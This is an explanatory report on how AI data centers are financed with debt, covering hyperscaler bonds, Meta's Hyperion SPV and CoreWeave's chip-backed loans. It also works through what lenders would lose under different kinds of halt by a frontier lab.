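# Debt-financed AI data centers and what lenders would lose if a frontier lab halted

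## How AI data centers are paid for with borrowed money

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. Those two rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies or landlords, which borrow to put up the buildings and buy the chips. Lenders to these projects expect to be repaid from rent, and much of the money for that rent comes from the labs' monthly payments.

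A frontier lab might halt some of its work because a model proves unsafe, a government orders it to, or it runs out of money. Lenders' losses would depend on what the lab stops doing. They would lose money immediately only if the lab stopped paying rent on its data centers, whether or not it kept training models.

### From company cash to debt

In the first years of the AI boom, the largest technology companies mostly paid for their own data centers. Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, cite estimates of $500 billion to $600 billion for the initial investment since 2023. This money came from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. A significant part of it seems to have come from their retained earnings, the profits they kept instead of paying out to shareholders.

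Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, says in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* (August 2026) that the five hyperscalers covered most of their capital spending (buildings and equipment) from operating cash flow through 2024. That spending was about $380 billion in 2025 and on course to roughly double in 2026. Their bond sales rose from an average of about $28 billion a year in 2020–2024 to about $120 billion in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, their capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow, according to Goldman Sachs figures in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, a summary of CNBC's reporting.

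Hyperscalers sold $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026 up to 4 November, according to data from the financial information company LSEG in Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. That is about a fifth of all US investment-grade issuance, meaning bonds from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Goldman Sachs's count of hyperscaler borrowing in 2026 was lower, at $296 billion. The bank expects bonds to pay for 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. Most of the money still comes from elsewhere, chiefly the companies' own cash flow.

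Smaller firms do not have that kind of cash. They include property developers that build data centers for hyperscalers. They also include neoclouds, which are younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 provides the widest official count of this debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that companies issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6% of investment-grade issuance by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. The Fed puts the public debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion.

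Even the $680 billion leaves out debt that borrowers sell directly to a few investors under Section 4(a)(2), according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed counted public deals and securities under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade bonds that the issuer has not registered for sale to the public. A good deal of private lending uses Section 4(a)(2) instead.

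### Who has lent what

Hepp sorted the debt by channel. His map, rounded, looks like this:

| Channel | Amount | What repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion | The company's whole income |
| Project and data center finance | $250 billion | Rent from particular sites |
| Private credit | $200 billion (Hepp's estimate) | Varies from loan to loan |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Payments from a pool of leases or assets |
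| Loans to specialist compute providers, secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | Fees for the use of the chips |
| Vendor financing and guarantees by suppliers | No reliable measure | Varies |

If the categories do not overlap, they total about $1.07 trillion. Nearly half of that is hyperscaler debt, and a holder of Microsoft bonds faces little risk from one lab's troubles because Microsoft repays its bonds from all its revenue. Repayment of the other $545 billion or so depends more on particular tenants and machines.

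Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Banks pulled back from some lending after the 2008 financial crisis, and private funds filled the gap. Data centers suited these funds because they have large sums to lend and prefer capital-intensive projects, according to Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble*. Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from a pool of assets. Issuers usually divide them into slices, and holders of junior slices take losses before holders of senior ones.

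The riskier slices of data center debt are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles, according to the Fed report that Lichtenberg covers. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the wider field, including big technology firms, utilities and developers, though Hepp finds that banks mostly hold the safer positions. Nobody has a full view of who owes what to whom, and Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this opacity can make a sell-off worse. In a Fed survey of 23 market professionals in September and October 2026, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

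Debt is also only part of what the large companies have promised. At seven of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) the Fed found more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and more than $2 trillion in other commitments. Two kinds of promise make up most of this second sum:

- Under a *take-or-pay contract* the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Example: a lab reserves 10,000 chips for five years, leaves them idle in the third year, and owes the full fee for that year.
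- Under a *residual value guarantee* someone promises lenders or owners a payment, up to a cap, if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum when a lease ends. Example: a guarantor promises that a building will be worth $60 million at the end of the lease, it fetches $45 million, and the guarantor pays the missing $15 million.

The Fed reached the $3 trillion total by adding up future payments at face value, and it warns against comparing that total directly with debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the number from the seven companies' filings and concluded that most of it is their own leases and orders, with guarantees for other companies at about 4%. The source is a Substack newsletter, but its conclusion fits the Fed's warning. For lenders, the total matters less than the support these promises give borrowers. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top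 of worries about financial system*, reports the Fed's observation that long contracts, leases and guarantees from big firms help smaller third parties finance their projects.

### One dollar, from the lab to the lender

Suppose a lab rents computing capacity from a cloud company under a ten-year take-or-pay contract. The cloud company leases the building from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up to own one project and borrow against it, so that the debt stays off its sponsor's books. The SPV has borrowed from a private credit fund. The amounts in cents are invented, but the order of payments is typical.

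1. The lab pays the cloud company one dollar. It earned the dollar from customers or raised it from investors.
2. The cloud company puts 50 cents toward the cost of the chips, which make up over half the cost of building a data center by the reckoning of the investor Paul Kedrosky in the Axios article. Another 20 cents cover electricity, staff and its own profit. It pays the remaining 30 cents to the SPV as rent.
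3. The SPV spends 3 cents on insurance, property tax and upkeep.
4. Out of the 27 cents left, the SPV pays the lender 20 cents in interest and principal.
5. The last 7 cents go to the SPV's owners, who put up the part of the building cost that the loan did not cover.

This kind of lending, repaid from one project's income and secured on that project's assets, is called project finance. It is usually *non-recourse*, meaning the lender can claim the project's assets and income but not the sponsor's other property. For example, if a developer owns ten data centers through ten SPVs and one fails, its lender can seize that building but has no claim on the other nine.

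The lender in this chain has no contract with the lab. If the lab stops paying, the cloud company still owes the SPV 30 cents, and its ability to pay depends on its other income. Microsoft could pay the rent from its office software business, but a neocloud with three large customers might not be able to. In some deals, the lab leases directly from the SPV. In June 2026, for example, an SPV borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt.

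Several debts can therefore depend on one lab contract. Hepp points out that the same long-term agreement may count as an order backlog for the cloud company, evidence of future income for the lender, and a purchase commitment for the lab. An investor who owns the cloud company's shares, its bonds and part of the SPV's loan holds three assets that all depend on the same monthly payment.

The dollar may already have passed between the same companies before step 1. Cloud companies and chip makers invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on chips or computing capacity from those same investors. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) calls this circular financing. According to Schroeder, the Fed thinks rich companies may absorb losses that would otherwise reach the rest of the financial system, but their exposure to a downturn may be "substantially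 larger" than it appears on their balance sheets.

### What a lender relies on

Lenders look first at the tenant's credit, because an SPV with one building usually has one tenant. Older data center finance spread this risk across many customers. Bisnow, a property news outlet, reports that the rating agency Moody's rated $665 million of notes from the operator DataBank partly on the strength of DataBank's diverse customer base, with 1,750 customers across 36 data centers. The lender to an AI campus with a single hyperscaler as tenant depends instead on one very large company continuing to pay.

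Hepp warns that a ten-year contract protects a lender very little if the tenant can cancel it after 90 days. Even with a firm contract, the loan may come due while the SPV still owes most of it. Suppose the SPV borrows $80 million for five years and repays $2 million a year. At the end it still owes $70 million and must find a new lender. If credit is scarce by then, the SPV can default even though its tenant has never missed a payment. Callanan and Seligson (2025), in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, expected many current projects to need refinancing within three to five years. Moody's has since warned that weaker borrowers may struggle with loans due in 2027–29 (iAfrica, *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*).

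A loan can also outlast the lease. If the loan runs for 20 years and the lease for 15, the lender is betting that the tenant will renew or that another will take its place. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, asked in December 2025 whether it was prudent to accept 30 years of technological uncertainty on hyperscaler debt that sometimes yielded only about one percentage point more than US government bonds.

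Many chip and equipment loans are *delayed-draw term loans* (DDTLs). The lender and borrower agree on the full loan at the start, and the borrower draws the money in stages as the equipment is installed. This limits the lender's exposure in the early months. If a project stops halfway, the lender may have paid out only half the money, but the half-finished project may be worth much less than half of a finished one.

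Besides the contract, lenders have the assets and any guarantee as security. Two private lenders told Callanan and Seligson that some developers wanted to borrow more than the full cost of construction, in one case 150% of it, arguing that the building would be worth more once it was earning rent. A lender who agrees is lending against the lease, since an empty building would not cover the loan.

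A *backstop* is a promise by a company or a government to cover a debt if the borrower cannot. A guarantee from a stronger party, such as a residual value guarantee, is one form. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a campus in Ohio, pays out on "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events", according to wording quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. A tenant that idles its chips but keeps paying rent would not trigger it. A guarantee also depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. Hepp worries about chip makers as guarantors because AI companies stop paying under the same conditions in which they stop buying chips.

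### Why the age of the assets matters

A lender's *recovery value* is what it gets back from the collateral and any other claims when a borrower defaults. A data center loan may be backed by three kinds of asset, which age very differently. The building can be used for decades. The connection to the power grid hardly wears out, and it keeps its value as long as other companies want electricity at that location. The chips are the weakest collateral. Hepp writes that newer models displace them every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

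In an invented example, a company buys chips for $100 million, borrows $80 million of that, and repays the loan in equal yearly parts over five years. The chips lose 40% of their value each year. After one year they are worth $60 million and the company owes $64 million. After two years they are worth $36 million and it owes $48 million. At the start, the chips are worth $20 million more than the loan, but that cushion is gone within a year and does not return until the loan is almost repaid. If the company repaid over three years instead, it would owe about $53 million after one year and $27 million after two, less than the chips' value both times.

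A building that loses 3% of its value a year can easily support a 20-year loan, but a lender on chips needs fast repayment, a tenant who cannot leave, or a third party's guarantee, and preferably more than one of these. Lenders would lose more if several labs stopped paying at the same time, because many used chips would be put up for sale at once, pushing down the price for every lender. Some deals also let the borrower swap the collateral. Michelle Russell-Dowe of the asset manager Schroders told Callanan and Seligson that her firm dislikes trusts whose assets can change every few years, because the risk is hard to judge.

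### How a loan goes wrong

A *covenant* is a promise in a loan agreement, often about a ratio. For example, the SPV might promise to keep its income after running costs at or above 1.2 times its debt payments. In the chain above, the ratio is 27 divided by 20, or 1.35. If the cloud company negotiates its rent down from 30 cents to 26, the ratio falls to 23 divided by 20, or 1.15. The SPV has then broken its covenant, even though the lender has received every payment on time.

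An *event of default* is a breach that lets lenders demand immediate repayment or seize collateral. For example, the SPV might miss an interest payment and fail to pay it within the agreement's grace period. A broken covenant can also become an event of default, but lenders often waive the breach in return for a fee or a higher interest rate, because a building with a paying tenant is usually worth more to them than an empty one.

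A *cross-default* clause makes default on one debt count as default on another. For example, if a neocloud misses a payment on a loan for one batch of chips, the lender for a second batch may demand early repayment of its own loan, even if the neocloud has made every payment due on it.

Investors can insure against a borrower's default by buying a *credit default swap* (CDS). The price is in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, per year. Oracle's five-year CDS reached a record 325.45 basis points in October 2026, according to Reuters, so a year's protection on $10 million of Oracle debt cost about $325,000.

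Traders roughly estimate the chance of default by dividing that price by the share of the debt they expect lenders to lose. If lenders would lose 60%, Oracle's price implies a chance of about 5.4% a year (3.25% ÷ 0.6). The chance traders actually expect is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance want a profit for bearing the risk.

A credit default swap (CDS) pays out only after a *credit event*, an event listed in the contract, such as bankruptcy or failure to pay. For example, if Oracle missed a bond payment and the grace period ran out, protection sellers would have to pay. If OpenAI, a large Oracle customer, paused a training run, the price of Oracle's CDS might jump the same day, but the pause would not trigger a payout.

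### Four kinds of halt

People use "pause" for events that differ a great deal from a lender's point of view.

| | New training | New capacity contracts | Payments on signed contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Some or all of it stops | May continue | Continue |
| Spending halt | May continue | Stop, and existing contracts lapse when they end | Continue until then |
| Payment halt | May continue | May continue | Stop |
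| Industry-wide pause | Depends on the agreement or law | Depends on the agreement or law | Continue, at least at first |

In a *training pause*, the lab stops training some or all new models but keeps paying for the capacity it has contracted. It can still sell access to its existing models, so money keeps moving through the payment chain. Over time, though, lenders are at risk because a lab without new models may lose customers to rivals and eventually run out of money for the monthly payment.

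In a *spending halt*, the lab signs no new capacity contracts and lets existing ones expire, but still pays what it owes under them. Lenders whose loans end before the lab's contract does may be little affected. The halt hurts lenders who counted on a renewal and developers who began building before they had a tenant.

In a *payment halt*, a lab stops paying on contracts it has signed. This can happen without any pause in research, since a lab could run out of money while its training runs continue. Of the first three halts, only this one breaks the chain at step 1. The rest of the chain then depends on whether the cloud company can pay the rent from other income.

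An *industry-wide pause* is a training pause or a spending halt by all leading labs at once, by agreement or by law. Hepp mentions that US lawmakers proposed in July 2026 to let the government shut down the most powerful models. Signed contracts would stay in force during an industry-wide pause unless a law overrode them, but a cloud company whose customer left would struggle to find another lab to take over the chips.

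## Meta's Hyperion: a tenant that can leave but must pay to do so

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a hyperscaler that also trains its own AI models, so when it finances a campus through an SPV, there is no cloud company between the lab and the lender. Its largest deal of this kind paid for Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. The campus has a planned capacity of 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*.

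### The deal of October 2025

Meta (2025) announced on 21 October that it had formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, to build and own the campus. The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips, so the venture avoids owning the assets that lose value fastest. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

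Blue Owl's side raised money through a special-purpose vehicle, Beignet Investor, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds on 16 October. That is more than Blue Owl's 80% share of the costs, about $21.6 billion. Some of the extra money is probably for interest during construction, since the bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest and Meta pays no rent until 2029.

The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's AA-. In *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (2025), Sharon Goldman noted that no other agency had rated them and that their 6.58% yield was closer to junk-bond yields. Pimco, a large bond manager, took about $18 billion and BlackRock more than $3 billion. Meta's promise to protect lenders if it left the campus had set off a bidding war among them, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

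The borrower repays the principal gradually until May 2049, whereas most corporate bonds repay it all on the last day. Gradual repayment removes the refinancing risk that many data center loans carry. One buyer liked getting principal back even if AI ran into trouble, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an online guide to the deal.

Meta could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. *Study*, a newsletter post by findvalue23, compares the deal's 6.58% yield with 5.44% on Meta's own bonds due in 2053. Both findvalue23 and another newsletter, The Skinny on Wall Street, put the extra interest at about $6.5 billion over 24 years, assuming the full $27 billion stays outstanding throughout. If Beignet repays it in equal yearly installments from 2029, the extra interest is about $4.4 billion. Meta pays this through its rent, and in return it gets a short lease and keeps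 the debt off its balance sheet.

### A four-year lease on a campus built for decades

Hyperscalers usually lease data centers for at least ten years, according to Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*. Meta committed to four years at Hyperion, with options to extend to a total of 20. Rent for those four years is about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Each property has its own lease, so Meta could in principle keep some buildings and give up others.

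According to findvalue23's summary of S&P's rating report, rent starts on 1 June 2029 even if the builders are late. If a building opens six months late, Meta pays six months' rent on a building it cannot use and recovers the money gradually through credits. Meta also covers construction costs above 105% of the budget. Meta has publicly confirmed that the leases begin in 2029, but the rule on delays comes from the summary. If the summary is right, bondholders bear little of the construction risk.

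A 20-year lease from June 2029 would end one day after the bonds mature. If Meta uses every option to extend, its rent can repay the whole debt, but with a small margin. MTS puts the venture's income at about 1.12 times its debt payments, a figure based on a secondhand reconstruction of S&P's report. At that ratio, the venture could not make its debt payments in full if its income fell by about 11%. Lenders would want a bigger margin if the tenant were an ordinary company.

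### How the guarantee works

Meta can first leave in 2033, when Beignet will still owe most of the money it borrowed, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ended a lease or declined to renew it, it would have to pay if the property was then worth less than an agreed threshold and certain other conditions held.

The threshold is about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. It is also the most Meta could owe, and Meta would owe that much only if the campus were worthless. The guarantee fully protects bondholders only if the threshold stays above the remaining debt. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, has said that it does at every date, according to MTS. The threshold schedule, the lease and the remaining conditions are in an offering document that only large institutional investors can see.

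Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years. If it stays past the sixteenth year, it is committed to the last four years of rent, which run until the bonds mature. So at each date, the bondholders should have either another four years of rent or a payment that makes up for the campus's lost value. Whether they would get all their money back depends on the wording of the conditions.

### An example: Meta leaves in 2033

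The numbers in this example are invented, except for the rent. Suppose that after four years Beignet still owes bondholders $24 billion, the guarantee threshold has fallen to $25 billion, and Meta decides it no longer needs the campus.

1. Meta tells the venture that it will not renew any of the leases. It has paid $12.3 billion in rent by then.
2. An appraiser values the empty campus at $15 billion, because few other companies want so much computing space in rural Louisiana.
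3. Meta pays the venture the $10 billion difference between the threshold and the appraisal.
4. The venture sells the campus for $15 billion, which gives it $25 billion in total.
5. Bondholders receive the $24 billion they are owed. The venture's owners share the last $1 billion, of which Meta's 20% is $200 million.

The example ignores selling costs and assumes that bondholders are paid before the owners. Meta has spent about $22 billion for four years' use of the campus. Staying another four years at the same rent would have cost about $12.3 billion more, so leaving saves Meta very little over that period.

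The cost of leaving depends on what the campus is worth:

| Appraised value and sale price | Meta's payment | Total for the venture | Bondholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $24 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $24 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion | $24 billion |

Leaving costs Meta nothing if data centers are scarce and the campus has kept its value, but it is very expensive if the market has collapsed. Bondholders get the same amount either way, as long as the campus sells for its appraised value.

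Bondholders could lose money if the campus sells for less than its appraised value. Suppose the appraiser says $15 billion and the best offer is $12 billion. Meta still pays $10 billion, the venture has $22 billion, and bondholders are $2 billion short. The result would be different if the contract based Meta's payment on the sale price. Meta's announcement refers to the campus's "then-current value", while MTS describes a sale followed by a payment for any shortfall. The difference could matter a great deal in a bad market, when appraisals tend to lag behind offers.

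### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

Meta has to answer two accounting questions about Hyperion. One is whether it must consolidate the joint venture, which means reporting all the venture's assets and debts as its own. Under US rules, a company in Meta's position consolidates the venture if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance.

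Meta does not consolidate the venture, although it manages the construction and the property and is the only tenant. It argues that the most important decisions are about what to do with the campus if it leaves, such as finding new tenants or selling buildings, and it does not control those decisions.

Meta has committed to four years and can choose whether to stay longer, so it does not have to count 20 years of rent as an obligation today. The smaller obligation is a second reason for the short term, besides the flexibility that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, has emphasized.

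EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the decision not to consolidate but marked it as a *critical audit matter*, a label that US auditors must give to especially difficult judgments about important parts of the accounts. *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in the bond-market magazine IFR, quotes EY as calling the work "especially challenging" because of the judgment needed to decide which activities matter most and who directs them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had previously sent Meta a letter approving the treatment, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026).

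The debt is off Meta's balance sheet, but Meta discloses that it could lose up to about $46 billion on the venture, counting its investment, the rent, its remaining funding commitments and the full guarantee. IFR asks how the project can be off the balance sheet when Meta bears so much of its risk.

### Critics and defenders

Four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, cited Hyperion in a January 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators. They wrote that complex financing was making it easier for companies to obscure the state of their balance sheets and asked the council to investigate the risks of AI debt. According to Bisnow, Paul Kedrosky said on a podcast that companies use these financing vehicles because they do not want rating agencies to look at their spending.

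That charge only partly fits S&P's treatment of Hyperion. S&P examined and rated the deal, and according to MTS it will include eight years of assumed rent when it calculates Meta's debt. It leaves out the guarantee because Meta may never have to pay it. Moody's did not rate the bonds, and in February 2026 it complained that hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture" of what they owe.

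According to MTS, Cembalest has also written that Meta promised Blue Owl a minimum return, but Meta's announcement does not mention such a promise. If it exists, Meta carries much of the owners' risk as well as the lenders', and the deal looks even more like ordinary borrowing at a higher price.

Sean McDevitt, a partner at Arthur D. Little, the consulting firm that advised Meta on the deal, defends the structure. He told Goldman that outside money lets companies build more and faster than their own cash flow would allow, and he compared the deal to a mortgage. Global Data Center Hub, an industry publication, compared the risk to that of the 1990s, when telecom companies still owed debt on fiber-optic cable that sat unused.

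IFR doubted that other companies could copy the deal, since their auditors might not accept such a close judgment. Meta repeated it five months later, in July 2026, when an SPV called Sopaipilla Investor sold $12.5 billion of bonds for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock funds own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called the arrangement "a very robust structure", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*.

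The accounting dispute matters less to bondholders than to Meta's shareholders. Meta owes the same rent and guarantee whether or not it reports the venture's debt as its own. Bondholders could still suffer if an accounting change made Meta look more indebted and S&P lowered Meta's rating, because the rating on Beignet's bonds depends on it.

### The bonds fell without a pause

The bonds rose to more than 110 cents on the dollar within days of the sale. Pimco had a paper profit of about $2 billion and sold more than $1 billion of its holding, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025). By late July 2026 the price had fallen to about 96 cents. On 22 September it reached 94.4 cents, then a record low, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared* (2026). At that price, an $18 billion holding bought at face value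 would show a loss of about $1 billion.

Meta had not paused its AI work or missed a payment, and it was expanding the same campus. It now plans 5 gigawatts of capacity and more than $50 billion of investment there, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. On the day the bonds hit their low, Meta's shares rose by as much as 9%, two weeks after the company launched a popular personal AI agent.

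The sale of the El Paso bonds helps explain the fall, because they have a similar structure and the same tenant. They yielded about 7.5%, or 2.875 percentage points more than ten-year US government bonds, according to The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre*. Hyperion's bonds had started at 6.58%, about 2.25 points above government bonds. Roughly a third of the difference in yield came from higher government bond yields, and the rest was extra compensation for risk. The Business Times blamed a glut of very large bond sales and doubts about whether AI data centers would pay off. Investors would have reason to demand a higher yield on Hyperion's bonds too, even if they expected Meta to pay all its rent.

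### What a training pause at Meta would do

Hyperion is meant to house Meta's largest cluster of chips for training AI models, so a training pause could leave much of the campus idle. The known lease terms do not tie the rent to how much Meta uses the buildings. A one-year pause in 2027 would end before the first rent payment was due. If Meta paused in 2030, it would still owe the full rent of about $3.1 billion for the year.

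Meta could easily pay that. It earns most of its money from advertising, which does not depend on training a new frontier model every year, and its net income was $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. So a training pause would not cause a default by itself, unless the unpublished documents contain an unusual clause about pauses.

If a pause lasted until 2033, Meta could let its leases lapse, turning the pause into a spending halt. The guarantee would then apply. If other labs had also paused, few tenants would want the campus and its value would be low, but Meta would absorb most of that loss through a larger payment. Bondholders would bear the risk that the campus sold for less than its appraised value.

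Bondholders might also be repaid 16 years early. If the venture repaid the bonds at face value, an investor who had paid 94 cents on the dollar would profit, and one who had paid 110 cents would take a loss. Both would lose the interest they had expected between then and 2049.

Bondholders would fare much worse if Meta refused to pay either rent or the guarantee. They would be left with an empty campus and whatever the venture could recover from Meta in court. Other creditors would be making claims too, since Meta had about $238 billion of other binding commitments at the end of March 2026. But a company as profitable as Meta would have little reason to default just because it had stopped training models.

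The bonds' market price could drop as soon as Meta announced a pause, because investors might expect Meta to leave in 2033 or want to own less AI debt. A life insurer that planned to hold the bonds until 2049 could wait for its payments, but a bond fund whose clients were withdrawing money might have to sell at a loss.

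## CoreWeave: a heavily indebted middleman with a few large customers

Meta also rents computing capacity from other companies, including CoreWeave, a neocloud based in New Jersey. CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and later used its Nvidia chips for cloud computing, according to NDTV Profit. Meta can pay its bills from advertising, but CoreWeave depends on what a few customers pay to use its chips. Its lenders therefore depend much more directly on the labs' monthly payments than Hyperion's bondholders do.

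### Long leases and shorter contracts

CoreWeave buys AI chips, mostly from Nvidia and mostly with borrowed money. It installs them in data center space that it leases from other companies, often for 15 years or more. It then rents the computing capacity to customers such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI for shorter periods. According to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, some investors and analysts compare this to WeWork, which took long leases on office buildings and rented out desks by the month.

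Suppose CoreWeave leases a building for 15 years at $20 million a year and rents the capacity inside it to one lab for five years. When the lab's contract ends, CoreWeave still owes the landlord $200 million over the next ten years, and it has to find another customer for a building whose chips are five years old.

CoreWeave's real commitments are much larger. Core Scientific, a landlord in Texas, expects about $10 billion from a 12-year contract with CoreWeave. At the end of September 2026 CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and was using about 1.7 gigawatts, so most of the capacity it has committed to does not yet earn anything.

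### Debt, losses and customers

CoreWeave's revenue is growing very fast, but its debt is growing too. The 2025 figures come from Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026), those for the first nine months of 2026 from dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026), and the latest debt figure from CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026).

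| | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.13 billion | $8.31 billion |
| Net loss | $1.17 billion | $2.08 billion |
| Debt at the end of the period | $21.4 billion | $46.9 billion |

CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion, operating income of $207 million and net interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter of 2026. Interest was about four times operating income, and the company expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter.

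Lenders often look instead at adjusted EBITDA, which is income before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. CoreWeave's was $2.26 billion, or about 2.7 times its interest. But this leaves out the depreciation of its chips, a very large cost for a company whose main asset may be obsolete in a few years. Executives don't expect an adjusted profit until the first half of 2028, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

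Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and 67% in 2025 (Bakshi Finance). No other customer reached 10% in 2025. The largest customer's share had fallen to 30% by the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's filings identify customers by letter, so this customer may not be Microsoft (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*).

CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 describes two commitments from OpenAI:

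- up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, under an agreement of March 2025
- up to about $6.5 billion through 31 May 2031, under an agreement of May 2025 and a later order.

Together they come to about $18.4 billion. Meta had initially committed up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031, according to the extracts in *Wiki/Primary documents*. These sums are maximums, and CoreWeave must deliver the capacity to earn them. They are also out of date. CoreWeave says it expanded its relationship with OpenAI again in the third quarter of 2026, and its total backlog of contracted revenue nearly doubled from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion nine months later.

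### The loans from 2023 to 2025

CoreWeave borrows against these contracts through delayed-draw term loans. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, found that specific customer contracts secure every such loan it has filed. A deal typically works like this:

1. A customer signs a contract for computing capacity.
2. A separate CoreWeave subsidiary borrows to buy the chips for that contract, drawing the money as it installs them.
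3. The customer's payments cover the subsidiary's running costs and its debt payments.
4. Whatever is left goes up to the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc.

The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led the first loan, for $2.3 billion, in 2023. They joined Carlyle, BlackRock and others in a $7.5 billion loan in 2024, according to a Reuters report on KSL. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, gives the effective rate, which includes fees as well as interest, on each loan then outstanding.

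| Loan | Balance on 31 March 2026 | Final repayment | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | $1.4 billion | March 2028 | 15% |
| DDTL 2.0 | $4.4 billion | August 2030 | 11% |
| DDTL 2.1 | $3.0 billion | March 2031 | 9% |
| DDTL 3.0 | $1.7 billion | August 2030 | 9% |
| DDTL 4.0 | $1.3 billion | March 2032 | 7% |

CoreWeave's borrowing costs fell by more than half from the first loan to the fifth, partly because lenders became more familiar with chips as collateral. The customer behind the loan also matters. Under DDTL 2.1, lenders advance 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another. According to press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors, the first class is Microsoft's contracts and the second is OpenAI's. If so, the lenders wanted a larger cushion against OpenAI's failure than against Microsoft's.

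According to CoreWeave, DDTL 3.0 followed in the summer of 2025, with interest at 4 percentage points above SOFR, a US benchmark rate based on overnight loans. Its documents name OpenAI in a *cash trap*, a clause that stops the parent from taking the subsidiary's leftover cash when a listed event occurs. For example, if a customer got into financial trouble, the trap might hold back $10 million a month, giving lenders extra money in reserve before the customer had missed a payment.

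### The loans of 2026

In March 2026, CoreWeave agreed to the $8.5 billion DDTL 4.0 loan, which Moody's rated A3 and DBRS rated A (low). Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes it as the first investment-grade financing secured by this kind of equipment and a customer contract. CoreWeave's filings black out the customer's name, but press reports say it is Meta.

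The borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. Lenders have first claim on almost all of its assets and on the parent's shares in it. The loan is non-recourse apart from limited guarantees. The subsidiary must hold enough cash to cover about three months of interest, principal and running costs. The floating-rate part carries interest of SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points. The subsidiary had drawn about $4.6 billion by the end of September, based on figures in Trading Center's *Meta e CoreWeave, in preparazione un prestito da 4,5 miliardi secondo Bloomberg* (2026).

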